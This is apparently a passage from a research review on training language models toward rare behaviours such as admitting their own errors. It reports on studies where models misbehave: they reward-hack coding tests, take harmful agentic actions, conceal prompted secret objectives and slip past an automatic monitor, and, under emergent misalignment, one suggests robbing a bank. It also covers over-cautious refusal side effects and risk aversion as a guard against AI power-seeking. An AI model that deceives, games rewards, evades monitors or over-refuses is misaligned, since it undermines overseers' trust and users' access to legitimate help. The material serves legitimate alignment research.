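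The decline after the demonstrations surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that the sample programs solved every problem without using the other four rules, which taught the models to leave them out. Demonstrations that show only arithmetic errors could similarly weaken what a model learned from documents about reporting a misread instruction.

The charter experiment had better but still mixed results. The demonstrations used five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. On cases that depended on the other two, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly even without the documents.

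### When later training points another way

When demonstrations fit two explanations, documents can determine which one the model learns. In the charter experiment, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of test cases after training on 190 million tokens of documents about it, compared with 37% without them. The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2%, so that the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The rate fell to 13% with the documents and 5% without them, which cut the documents' effect from 53 percentage points to 8. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the rate only from 13% to 17%.

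Baines and colleagues found the same weakness, in a milder form, when they repeated the agentic misalignment experiment. With documents and good demonstrations, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 6% of cases. Replacing 2% of the demonstrations with ones that opposed the specification raised the rate to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Replacing 20% returned the model trained on documents to its original rate of 67%. Ordinary chat data could have the same effect on disclosure if it contains even a few conversations in which the assistant doesn't mention its own mistake.

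Later training on unrelated data can also weaken the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared training on documents about animal welfare with training on question-and-answer examples about it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 76.8% on their test of compassion after the documents and 40.4% after the examples. A version with no chat training or animal data scored 10.2%. The documents contained about 27 times as many training tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of format. After further training on 2,500 unrelated chat examples, the model trained on documents scored 47.9% and the one trained on question-and-answer examples scored 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The researchers suggest that their documents may have lost more of their effect than those of Tice and colleagues because they came after chat training instead of before it.

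RL can weaken the effect even when its reward doesn't favor either explanation. Baines and colleagues rewarded the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on voyages where the charter and the price agreed. Without written reasoning, the model that had read about the charter ended up following it only 8 points more often than one that hadn't, and both usually chose the cheapest crew.

### Differences between models

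The effect varies widely between models, only partly because of their size. The charter documents had no effect on Gemma 3 4B at any amount tested, up to 50 million tokens, but they did affect larger Gemma models.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six small models from different families. They asked whether documents and cheese chats together do more than the sum of their separate effects:

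interaction = T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose T is 40% with neither kind of training, 55% with documents only, 45% with chats only and 60% with both. The interaction is 60 − 45 − 55 + 40 = 0, because the documents add 15 points with or without the chats. In this case, the documents have taught the model the value directly, but have not changed what it learns from the chats.

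In 12 tests, covering two values on each of six models, the interaction was clearly positive in six, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model had the largest interaction for pro-American values and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had the reverse. The researchers could not obtain all the original data, and they trained each model only once, so some of this variation may be chance. But a developer can't assume a corpus that works on one model will work on another.

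O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found large differences within a single model family. They wanted to confine a bad behavior to one context, so their documents described assistants that give harmful advice only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice with a system prompt that placed it in this mode, and tested it without the invented word.

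The method worked on a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters. The model gave harmful advice on similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The method did not work consistently on the version with 30 billion parameters. On the version with 550 billion, it reduced misbehavior on the broader tests but barely changed the rate of harmful advice. The researchers had chosen their settings for the 120-billion-parameter model, which may explain why the method worked best on that model.

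More text did not always help. In a separate set of runs on the 120-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and was 38% with 1.8 billion. One possible explanation is that models learn a described behavior more easily than the conditions attached to it, so a very large corpus about harmful assistants starts to teach the model to be harmful.

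O'Brien and colleagues taught a model a conditional behavior, but the model did not keep strictly to the condition. When a system prompt placed it in "quarantine mode" without using the invented word, harmful advice rose from 21% to 51%. Disclosure is also conditional, so a model that learned about it from documents might similarly start to apologize whenever a conversation mentions mistakes.

Even documents about harmless subjects reduced misbehavior, though by less than documents about unsafe behavior. The harmless documents described a mode in which the assistant related everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or in which nothing changed. On average, they reduced misbehavior by 13 points on the broader tests, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behavior, and by 9 points on harmful advice itself, compared with 32. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no documents,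 did better on harmful advice and about as well on the broader tests.

### Reciting a rule and acting on it

A model trained on thousands of articles about disclosure may be able to explain why assistants should report their errors and still not report its own. Several of these studies tested separately whether models could explain a behavior and whether they showed it, and the results often differed.

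Baines and colleagues quizzed their models on the charter's rules and asked how they would choose a crew. They also asked about similar choices outside the invented world, such as whether to follow a fairness policy or buy from a cheaper supplier. The model trained with 2% opposing demonstrations answered almost exactly like the one trained with none. But when they had to assign crews, the first followed the charter in 13% of cases and the second in 90%. In the RL experiment, some models quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

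The Google DeepMind team tested recall of the traits with open-ended questions such as "What are three important values?" and tested behavior in long conversations and tasks with tools. In one test, another model tried over five turns to get Gemini to violate a trait. The team's early models could recall the traits but did not reliably show them. After the team improved the documents, midtraining helped on most of the behavioral tests and often added to the effect of demonstrations. Midtraining taught recall much better than demonstrations did, so a developer who tested only recall would overrate midtraining.

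*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used documents that described which behaviors a developer rewards but never how a model behaves, so the models had no examples of behavior to copy. In early experiments, the models reliably stated the new belief about what the developer rewards when asked directly, but the belief often had no visible effect on other tasks.

A belief that a model states consistently can even have the opposite effect from the one intended. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model that learns to do this on coding problems can also become more deceptive or harmful elsewhere. Inoculation prompting can prevent that spread by presenting the cheating as acceptable, so the researchers tried to teach the same idea through 56,000 documents.

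The documents seemed to work. Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favorably, defended this view in debates, and approved more of its own cheating. The researchers then used RL to teach it to cheat. On a combined measure of misbehavior, where higher is worse, runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and runs with neither documents nor inoculation prompting scored 0.25 to 0.36. Inoculation prompting during RL kept the scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

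A second set, of 19,000 documents, did have the intended effect. It linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After RL taught the model to cheat, it judged actions this way much more often. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, though they tested only one model and one kind of RL task. If so, documents about disclosing errors may work well on a model that has never connected assistants with disclosure, but badly on one that has learned that a good assistant sounds sure of its work.

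## Tests of transfer from a related behavior

Prompts, demonstrations and documents all require someone to obtain or describe the wanted behavior. With transfer, the developer trains the model on a related behavior that is easy to produce and score, then measures the wanted one, which never appeared in training. For example, a developer can easily write thousands of exchanges in which a user asks whether the model's last answer was true. If training on these also made the model admit its errors without being asked, the developer wouldn't need any examples of it doing so. Anthropic's training of Claude on difficult advice, covered in a later section, also relies on transfer.

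The developer has to guess which behaviors are related closely enough. Researchers have offered several explanations of transfer, and each gives different advice.

### Why training one behavior might change another

Training on one behavior may transfer to another because the two share a skill. Training on small graphs helped Prakash and Buvanesh's model with large ones because both required the same search. If transfer depends on a shared skill, it fails when the wanted behavior includes a step that the training left out. For example, a model trained only to answer "Was that true?" gets no practice in raising the subject unprompted.

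Alternatively, both behaviors may depend on the same direction in the model's activations. In the two-number example from the section on steering vectors, the log-odds of disclosure are three times the first number, minus the second, minus 12.7, and the activations start at (1.5, 1). If training on a related behavior shifts them by (2, 0), the log-odds rise by 6 and disclosure goes from 0.01% to about 4%. If training shifts them by (1, 3), disclosure doesn't change. Transfer would then fail between behaviors that look alike to people if training on them shifts the activations differently. Successful transfer could also make the model admit more often to errors it hadn't made, because the shift would apply whether or not there was an error.

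The third explanation is that training on one behavior can change others by changing the character that the model plays. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, summarize a version called the persona selection model. In this account, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

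Suppose a model assigns a 0.02% probability to the Assistant being a candid character, who discloses half of all errors, and the remaining probability to it being an ordinary one, who never does. The model then discloses 0.01% of errors. Suppose also that the candid Assistant would give a certain training response 90% of the time and the ordinary one 10% of the time. If training works like updating a belief, each example of that response multiplies the odds of the candid Assistant by 9. Four examples raise its probability to 57% and the rate of disclosure to 28%. But if both characters would give the response equally often, even honest examples have no effect.

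The explanations can overlap, since a model might represent a persona as a direction.

### Admitting factual errors and secret objectives

*Spilling the Beans* reports the clearest case of transfer from a measured rate of zero. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors, a method they call self-report fine-tuning, and the model then also admitted to secret objectives. They trained it on the false answers as well as the admissions, so the model also learned to give some false answers.

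The test tasks took 20 to 150 turns, in which the model used tools or talked with a user. The researchers measured its answers about whether it had a secret objective with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average F1 score was 0 before the fine-tuning and 0.98 after it. F1 combines recall, the share of cases with a secret objective in which the model admitted it, and precision, the share of its admissions that were correct.

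The researchers collected 20 transcripts for each of four tasks and asked each question ten times per transcript. The original model's true rate of admission could have been up to about 0.4% if those 800 answers were independent, or up to about 4% if answers hardly varied within a transcript. So the starting rate was low, but we can't tell whether it was as low as one in 10,000.

The fine-tuned model also revealed what its objectives were. The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as disclosed if it came up in at least five of ten interviews. The fine-tuned model disclosed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model disclosed none. The interviews began with a multiple-choice question and then became more open. When the researchers skipped that question and started with more open ones, the fine-tuned model more often denied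 having an objective or refused to answer.

Questions about harm worked less well. Some of the objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful, and the researchers suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to call itself harmful or unsafe. Although the fine-tuning made the model more candid about what it was doing, it had no significant effect on how often the model completed its secret objectives or escaped an automatic monitor.

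The objectives came from prompts, so the model could admit to them by reporting text in its context, without having to find an error or work out its own motives. Admitting an objective also meant disobeying the instruction to keep it secret, and fine-tuning had made the model less obedient in general. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. The researchers think this drop in obedience contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

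Writing the start of the model's answer for it might have worked as well as fine-tuning. When the researchers began Claude Sonnet 4's answer with words such as "My secret objective is", it disclosed every detail without any fine-tuning. But Claude already disclosed up to 40% of the details without this opening, and the researchers couldn't run the same test on GPT-4.1. The opening also held up less well than fine-tuning when the prompt supplied an innocent objective as a cover story. Claude's disclosure fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 disclosed as much as before on three of the four.

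### What the training examples had to contain

GPT-4.1 already judged its previous answers correctly 99% of the time before any fine-tuning, so it had little to learn from the admissions alone. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied as context, most of the transfer disappeared. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model disclosed no details on any task. Transfer partly returned when a system prompt told the model to give the false answers.

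Training the model on the false answers alone lowered the accuracy of its later admissions from 99% to 72%. The full method therefore seems to create some dishonesty and then correct it. If we treat these accuracies as probabilities, the loss on a correct admission rises from 0.01 to 0.33 nats, so there is about 33 times as much loss to correct.

The admissions also had to match what the model believed. The researchers built another training set from hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same false answer. Teaching the model to call that answer false produced almost no transfer, even though the admissions were correct. Reversing the labels, so that the model called its own answer true and the correct answer false, restored much of the transfer.

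Both versions used the same format, so learning to answer "yes" or "no" in that format can't explain the difference. The persona explanation can, because an Assistant that contradicts its own beliefs isn't showing candor. A shared direction for sincerity would explain it equally well. These results favor training disclosure on errors that the model made itself and can recognize, but would not otherwise admit.

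Other studies of honesty training started from behavior that was less rare. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that training models to report their own deception raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five test settings, three of which used models trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models that their developers had trained to withhold facts about certain political topics. In one model, honesty training on unrelated topics raised the share of facts disclosed over ten answers from 26% to 73%. Training on ordinary chat data produced a smaller gain, so part of the improvement may have come from weakening the earlier training rather than teaching honesty.

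A comparison run can separate these effects, as Africa and Pfau (2026) showed in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of 400 bloggers from their writing, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained one copy of the model on its correct inferences and another on its wrong ones. The two copies' scores on unrelated honesty tests changed by nearly the same amount. Without the copy trained on correct inferences, they might have attributed the change to the false content.

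Another training set contained 34 wrong inferences that were especially persuasive. A simple classifier could recover the correct answer from the model's activations in 74% of these cases, so the model often seemed to have information that contradicted what it wrote. Training on them made the model slightly less honest about censored topics but had no effect on a test of lying under pressure. A prompt that told the model to deceive had no consistent effect, possibly because such an instruction can act as an inoculation prompt.

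The ability to recognize lies may not transfer well either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors barely did better than models that were only prompted to look for lies. So a model taught to recognize arithmetic errors might not recognize a misread instruction.

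### Later work on self-reports

OpenAI's confession training is harder to interpret as a test of transfer because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well beforehand. Later researchers have tried to separate the reporting from the assistant's ordinary work.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a conversation role, called the observer, that answers questions about the assistant. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on two kinds of question. In one, the observer read a user's message and predicted something about the assistant's reply. In the other, it read a reply and explained the assistant's behavior without seeing the instruction that caused it, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They then tested the observer on behaviors that its training didn't cover, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

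The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random case with the bad behavior than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| A model trained to read the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Honesty training, then asking the assistant | 0.864 |
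| The observer's training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Observer | 0.907 |

Two larger models trained on the same questions about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that the observer used information from the computation it shares with the assistant, as well as what it learned from the training data. The result fits the idea that describing ordinary behavior and describing misbehavior draw on the same skill, so practice at the first helps a model with the second.

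AUROC depends only on how a method ranks cases, so we can't convert these scores into rates of disclosure. For example, a model that gave a 2% chance of "yes" after every lie and 1% after every honest answer would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but it would almost never admit to lying. Simply asking scored 0.776, so much of the information was available without special training.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two functions more completely by storing the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't damage or improve the main model's behavior. This design suits an auditor who asks questions afterward, but it wouldn't make an assistant volunteer an error during a conversation.

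### Emergent misalignment

Transfer can also introduce behavior the developer doesn't want. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote 6,000 questions in each field and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They tested the copies on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do if it ruled the world. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing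 a bank.

The copies trained on correct answers did not show this behavior, so it was probably very rare in the original model. None of the training examples contained it. Emergent misalignment is therefore some of the best evidence that transfer can produce a behavior the model almost never shows, though in this case the behavior is harmful.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the model by using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to compare the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active corresponds to a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies' activations suppressed their misalignment. In this case, the persona and the shared direction appear to describe the same mechanism.

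*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports one honesty direction that helped in four unrelated settings, which is further evidence for a shared direction. Steering along it raised honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% in models instructed to lie and from 46.2% to 79.4% in models with emergent misalignment. These starting rates are far above the running example's.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward gives the model much less information than a written response does, so they suggest the model may already have had a representation of general misalignment. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Safety training made little difference when they used SFT on GPT-4o. They suspect the starting behavior matters more in RL because the model generates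 its own training data.

Training on insecure code made the model misaligned, but further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment completely. If honesty acquired through transfer is equally fragile, a small amount of ordinary training could remove it too.

Later replications show that the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, using 3,202 test items. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. If a behavior's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, they measured the change as

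Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 0% to 20% therefore counts as 0.2, while a rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. This matters for deception because it already occurred in 46% to 70% of the original models' answers. Deception increased in every model, but these increases are not evidence of transfer from a near-zero start.

The average change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because its unusual architecture prevented the fine-tuning method from modifying much of the network. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts changed very little, which rules out the prompts as the cause. The researchers trained each combination only once.

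Persona features are only one of several competing explanations. Others are based on the intent that the training data implies or on the training process itself. Since researchers have tested these explanations on different models and data, the results so far don't show which is right.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether good behavior could spread in the same way. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, along with criteria for a good response. For example, a conversation might test whether the assistant corrects an unsupported medical claim.

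The researchers then ran RL with 5% of the training data drawn from these conversations and 95% from OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard mixture. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the other model scored 0.607.

The model already showed these traits to some degree. The scores are averages over graded responses, not rates of occurrence, but a baseline of 0.406 means many responses were at least partly good. Jagadeesh and colleagues also did not use synthetic documents to elicit the traits first, so RL had to start from responses the model already gave. The experiment therefore shows how far an existing tendency can spread, but not how to start one.

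The model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety and health. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on three. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, but the average gain there was smaller, at 3.6 points.

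With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten, so the conversations alone did not produce the improvement.

The strongest test of transfer used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model outperformed the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A measure of general misalignment also improved, but by too little to rule out chance. In the reverse experiment, training without any health or science conversations still improved scores on health evaluations.

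A shared skill seems unlikely to explain why health conversations reduced cheating on code, unless that skill is as general as being honest about what one can do. The persona explanation fits better, but one persona doesn't seem to explain everything. Across a range of OpenAI models, the researchers found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment evaluations. If a single persona determined all of these behaviors, the scores should be much more strongly correlated.

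Some of the improvement could have come from refusing more requests. The new model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. However, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only questions that both models answered were counted. So refusals can't explain most of the gain, but a developer using this method would have to watch for excessive caution.

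The researchers also tested whether the improvement persisted when they instructed the model to adopt a harmful or helpful persona. They put these instructions before the conversations in five health and mental health evaluations. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Added instruction | Baseline | With beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
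| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful instructions lowered the new model's scores much less than the baseline's, while the helpful instruction raised both by about the same amount. The new model had therefore become more resistant to harmful instructions without becoming less responsive to instructions in general.

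In a final test, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. Scores on three broader alignment evaluations fell by 0.07 to 0.16 for the model with beneficial-trait RL and by 0.27 to 0.46 for the comparison model. Unlike the baseline in the other experiments, this comparison model had received no RL. The difference could mean that beneficial traits protect a model from emergent misalignment, or that any long period of RL makes a model's behavior harder to change.

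## Direct comparisons of the routes on the same task

The studies described so far used different models, behaviors and measures, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their results. Ranking them requires testing them on the same behavior. Several groups have done this for risk aversion, a preference for smaller, more certain rewards over larger, riskier ones.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes risk aversion as a second line of defense in case an AI turns out to have harmful goals. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources. People would have to offer a risk-neutral AI more than half of those resources to keep it from trying, but a small, dependable payment would be enough for a sufficiently risk-averse one.

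Risk aversion is easier to score than disclosure because a developer can calculate the right answer to every question. It is also a fair test of methods for teaching uncommon behavior, because a model may choose the right answer only about 2% of the time before training.

### The target

These studies mostly aim for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). An agent with CARA values a change of x dollars in its wealth at

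u(x) = −e^(−αx),

where a larger coefficient α means more risk aversion. It chooses the gamble with the highest average u. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the guaranteed amount that the agent considers just as good:

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)].

With α = 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the agent, because the average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about 38. The agent would therefore take a guaranteed $40 over this gamble, although the gamble pays $50 on average. A larger prize makes the gamble worth more, but never more than about $69, because u cannot rise above zero.

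The same agent still accepts good gambles. It values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so it would choose that gamble over a guaranteed $5. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem. Forethought compares a 51% chance of being paid $394 for cooperating with a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. An agent with α = 0.01 would cooperate, but a more risk-averse agent with α = 0.1 would steal.

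### Training on small prizes and testing on enormous ones

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on gambles with astronomically large prizes, where it could cooperate for a likely, moderate payment or rebel for a less likely but far larger one. Developers would face the same gap between training and deployment stakes, since they can't safely offer a model real gambles that large.

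*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) later repeated three of the methods. For SFT, the model imitated 1,000 written answers that worked through the CARA calculation. Tie training was the same, except that 300 of the questions had two or three equally good options. DPO used 600 pairs of answers, in which the chosen answer reasoned like a CARA agent and the rejected one like a risk-neutral agent.

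Before training, Qwen3-8B cooperated in about 2% of the astronomical cases. The rate rose to about 70% with SFT or tie training, 52% with DPO and 39% with a steering vector. What the model learned from small gambles therefore carried over only partly to stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The best models still rebelled about 30% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues consider too often for a safeguard.

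The starting rate of 2% is 200 times that of the running example. Steering multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 31. The same factor would raise disclosure from one in 10,000 to only 0.3%.

The comparison did not include RL, which might well have worked too. With a 2% success rate, about 28% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one success. Zhang and colleagues could also have scored the answers with a reward model they trained, which preferred risk-averse reasoning to the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs.

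Small differences between the methods may not mean much. The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat different results: 65% for SFT, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO. It also reports that steering did poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

### Teaching the trait without the test format

Dhoot and colleagues tried context distillation instead. They wrote a constitution of 8 to 13 statements that describe a risk-averse agent and give the CARA formula, and showed it only to the teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. None of the questions used the format of Zhang and colleagues' test, a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

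For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with SFT, tie training and DPO on the small gambles from that test. The table shows how often each model made the CARA choice, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The researchers tried 12 constitutions on each model.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or prompt | 44% | 19% | 10% | 14% |
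| Best student's constitution, as a prompt | 85% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Students, average of 12 | 49% | 32% | 77% | 69% |
| Best student | 54% | 39% | 86% | 91% |
| SFT | 69% | 19% | 66% | 47% |
| Tie training | 52% | 16% | 59% | 89% |
| DPO | 47% | 43% | 11% | 13% |

No training method was best on every model. DPO, which raised Qwen3-8B from 2% to 52%, had almost no effect on either Gemma model. SFT did best on the smaller Qwen model but had no effect on the larger one.

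Prompting worked about equally well on all four models, so a developer couldn't have used it to predict which ones would learn from distillation. The training method may have contributed to the difference in distillation results, because the researchers trained small sets of added weights that covered only some of the attention layers in the Qwen models. Domingues and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their fine-tuning barely changed Qwen3.8-27B.

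The rates before training were far higher than in the running example. This matters because the researchers used the version of the distillation loss weighted by the student's probabilities. The slope of that loss is only about 0.001 for disclosure in the running example, but about 0.36 for a one-parameter policy that starts at Gemma-4-12B's 10% and has a teacher at 87%. Success from 10% is therefore weak evidence that the method would work from one in 10,000.

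### When the format changes

A model trained on menus of gambles might learn how to answer menus without becoming more risk-averse in general. Dhoot and colleagues tested for this with four kinds of question that none of the methods had used in training. The model had to make the choice as part of a larger task, act on its choice by using a tool, interpret probabilities given in words such as "likely", or divide a budget between a gamble and a safe option.

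| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or prompt | 55.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| Best student's constitution, as a prompt | 82.2% | 91.9% | 73.3% | 84.5% |
| Best student | 89.5% | 95.0% | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| SFT | 54.8% | 45.7% | 85.0% | 63.0% |
| Tie training | 56.5% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| DPO | 52.4% | 49.2% | 46.4% | 50.6% |

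On the Qwen models, the best students clearly beat all three baselines, which scored between 46% and 57%, and also beat their own teachers. On Gemma-4-12B, SFT and tie training beat the best student, but on Gemma-4-31B only tie training did.

The budget question shows how training on one format can fail. After SFT, both Qwen models usually answered in about nine tokens and put the whole budget into the gamble. The Qwen students wrote thousands of tokens and usually chose an amount close to the CARA optimum.

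Oddly, the Qwen students did much better on unfamiliar formats than on the standard test. This may be because every model's system prompt on the standard test included instructions to think briefly and return only the label of its choice. The new tests had no such prompt, so the students could work through the calculation, as the constitution recommends. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers did well on the standard test too.

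The best-student results favor distillation because they come from the best of 12 constitutions, while each baseline had a single run. On the standard test, the best Gemma-4-31B student narrowly beat tie training, but the average student was 20 points behind it. The researchers chose the best students before running the new tests, so lucky scores on those tests did not influence the choice, but the baselines still had no comparable chance to improve through selection.

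### How long to train and how to word the constitution

The Gemma models learned late. The best Gemma-4-31B student scored only 31% on the standard test after 4 million training tokens, but it reached 74% after 8 million and 91% by the end, at about 27 million. The best Gemma-4-12B student rose from 20% to 83% between 4 and 8 million. A developer who stopped at 4 million would have concluded that the method barely worked. The best Qwen3.5-9B student peaked early, at 59% after 1 million tokens, and then slipped to 54%.

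Control constitutions show that the content mattered. Students that learned from a risk-seeking constitution ended at 3% to 4% on the Gemma models. Students that learned from one about an enthusiastic guide to a small mineral museum ended at 19% to 22%, slightly above where they started.

The wording of the constitutions also affected the scores. Six of them described the agent in statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control." The other six gave procedures, such as what to do whenever a decision involves those resources. On Gemma-4-31B, students of the descriptive constitutions averaged 80% and students of the procedural ones 57%. On the other three models, the descriptive wording led by only 4 to 6 points. Adding worked examples usually lowered the score.

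When the researchers used the constitutions only as prompts, the two kinds of wording did about equally well, so testing prompts would not have shown which wording was better for training. To train a model to disclose its mistakes, a developer might start with "I tell people when I find a mistake in my work" instead of a procedure for checking, but would need to compare the wordings after training.

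### Over-caution and other side effects

The best Gemma-4-31B student answered every question correctly in three of the new formats, but on all 64 budget questions it put nothing into the gamble. In a fifth test, the gamble was good enough for a CARA agent to accept. The teacher accepted it every time and the student rejected it every time, so the student had learned to avoid gambles but not when to accept one.

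Most of the tests didn't reveal this, because the cautious answer was usually correct. A disclosure test that used only conversations containing errors would have the same weakness.

Some questions in the standard test checked for excessive caution: an agent with α = 0.1 would make the wrong choice on them. The same student's score on these questions fell from 82% before training to 62% after. SFT and tie training raised the score to between 96% and 99% on both Gemma models, probably in part because both methods trained on the exact calculation in nearly the same format.

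Risk aversion also spread unevenly to other resources. The best Gemma-4-31B student made the CARA choice in 81% of gambles over computing time, up from 23%, but its rate for gambles over human lives stayed at 15%. For a user's money, the rate rose only from 21% to 26%. That small increase may be the right result, because under the constitution the agent should be cautious only with its own resources and follow users' preferences when handling theirs.

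Distillation also made the models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The table shows how often they did so on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

| Model | Before training | Risk-averse students, average of 12 | Museum-guide student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

On the Qwen models, much of the rise may come from distillation itself, since more than half of it also occurred with the museum-guide constitution. On the Gemma models, nearly all of the rise seems to come from the risk-averse content. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

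### Examples in the prompt and answers of one letter

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared methods on simpler gambles with two options. They trained six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to match six attitudes to risk, including risk-seeking ones. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so none of the target choices was rare.

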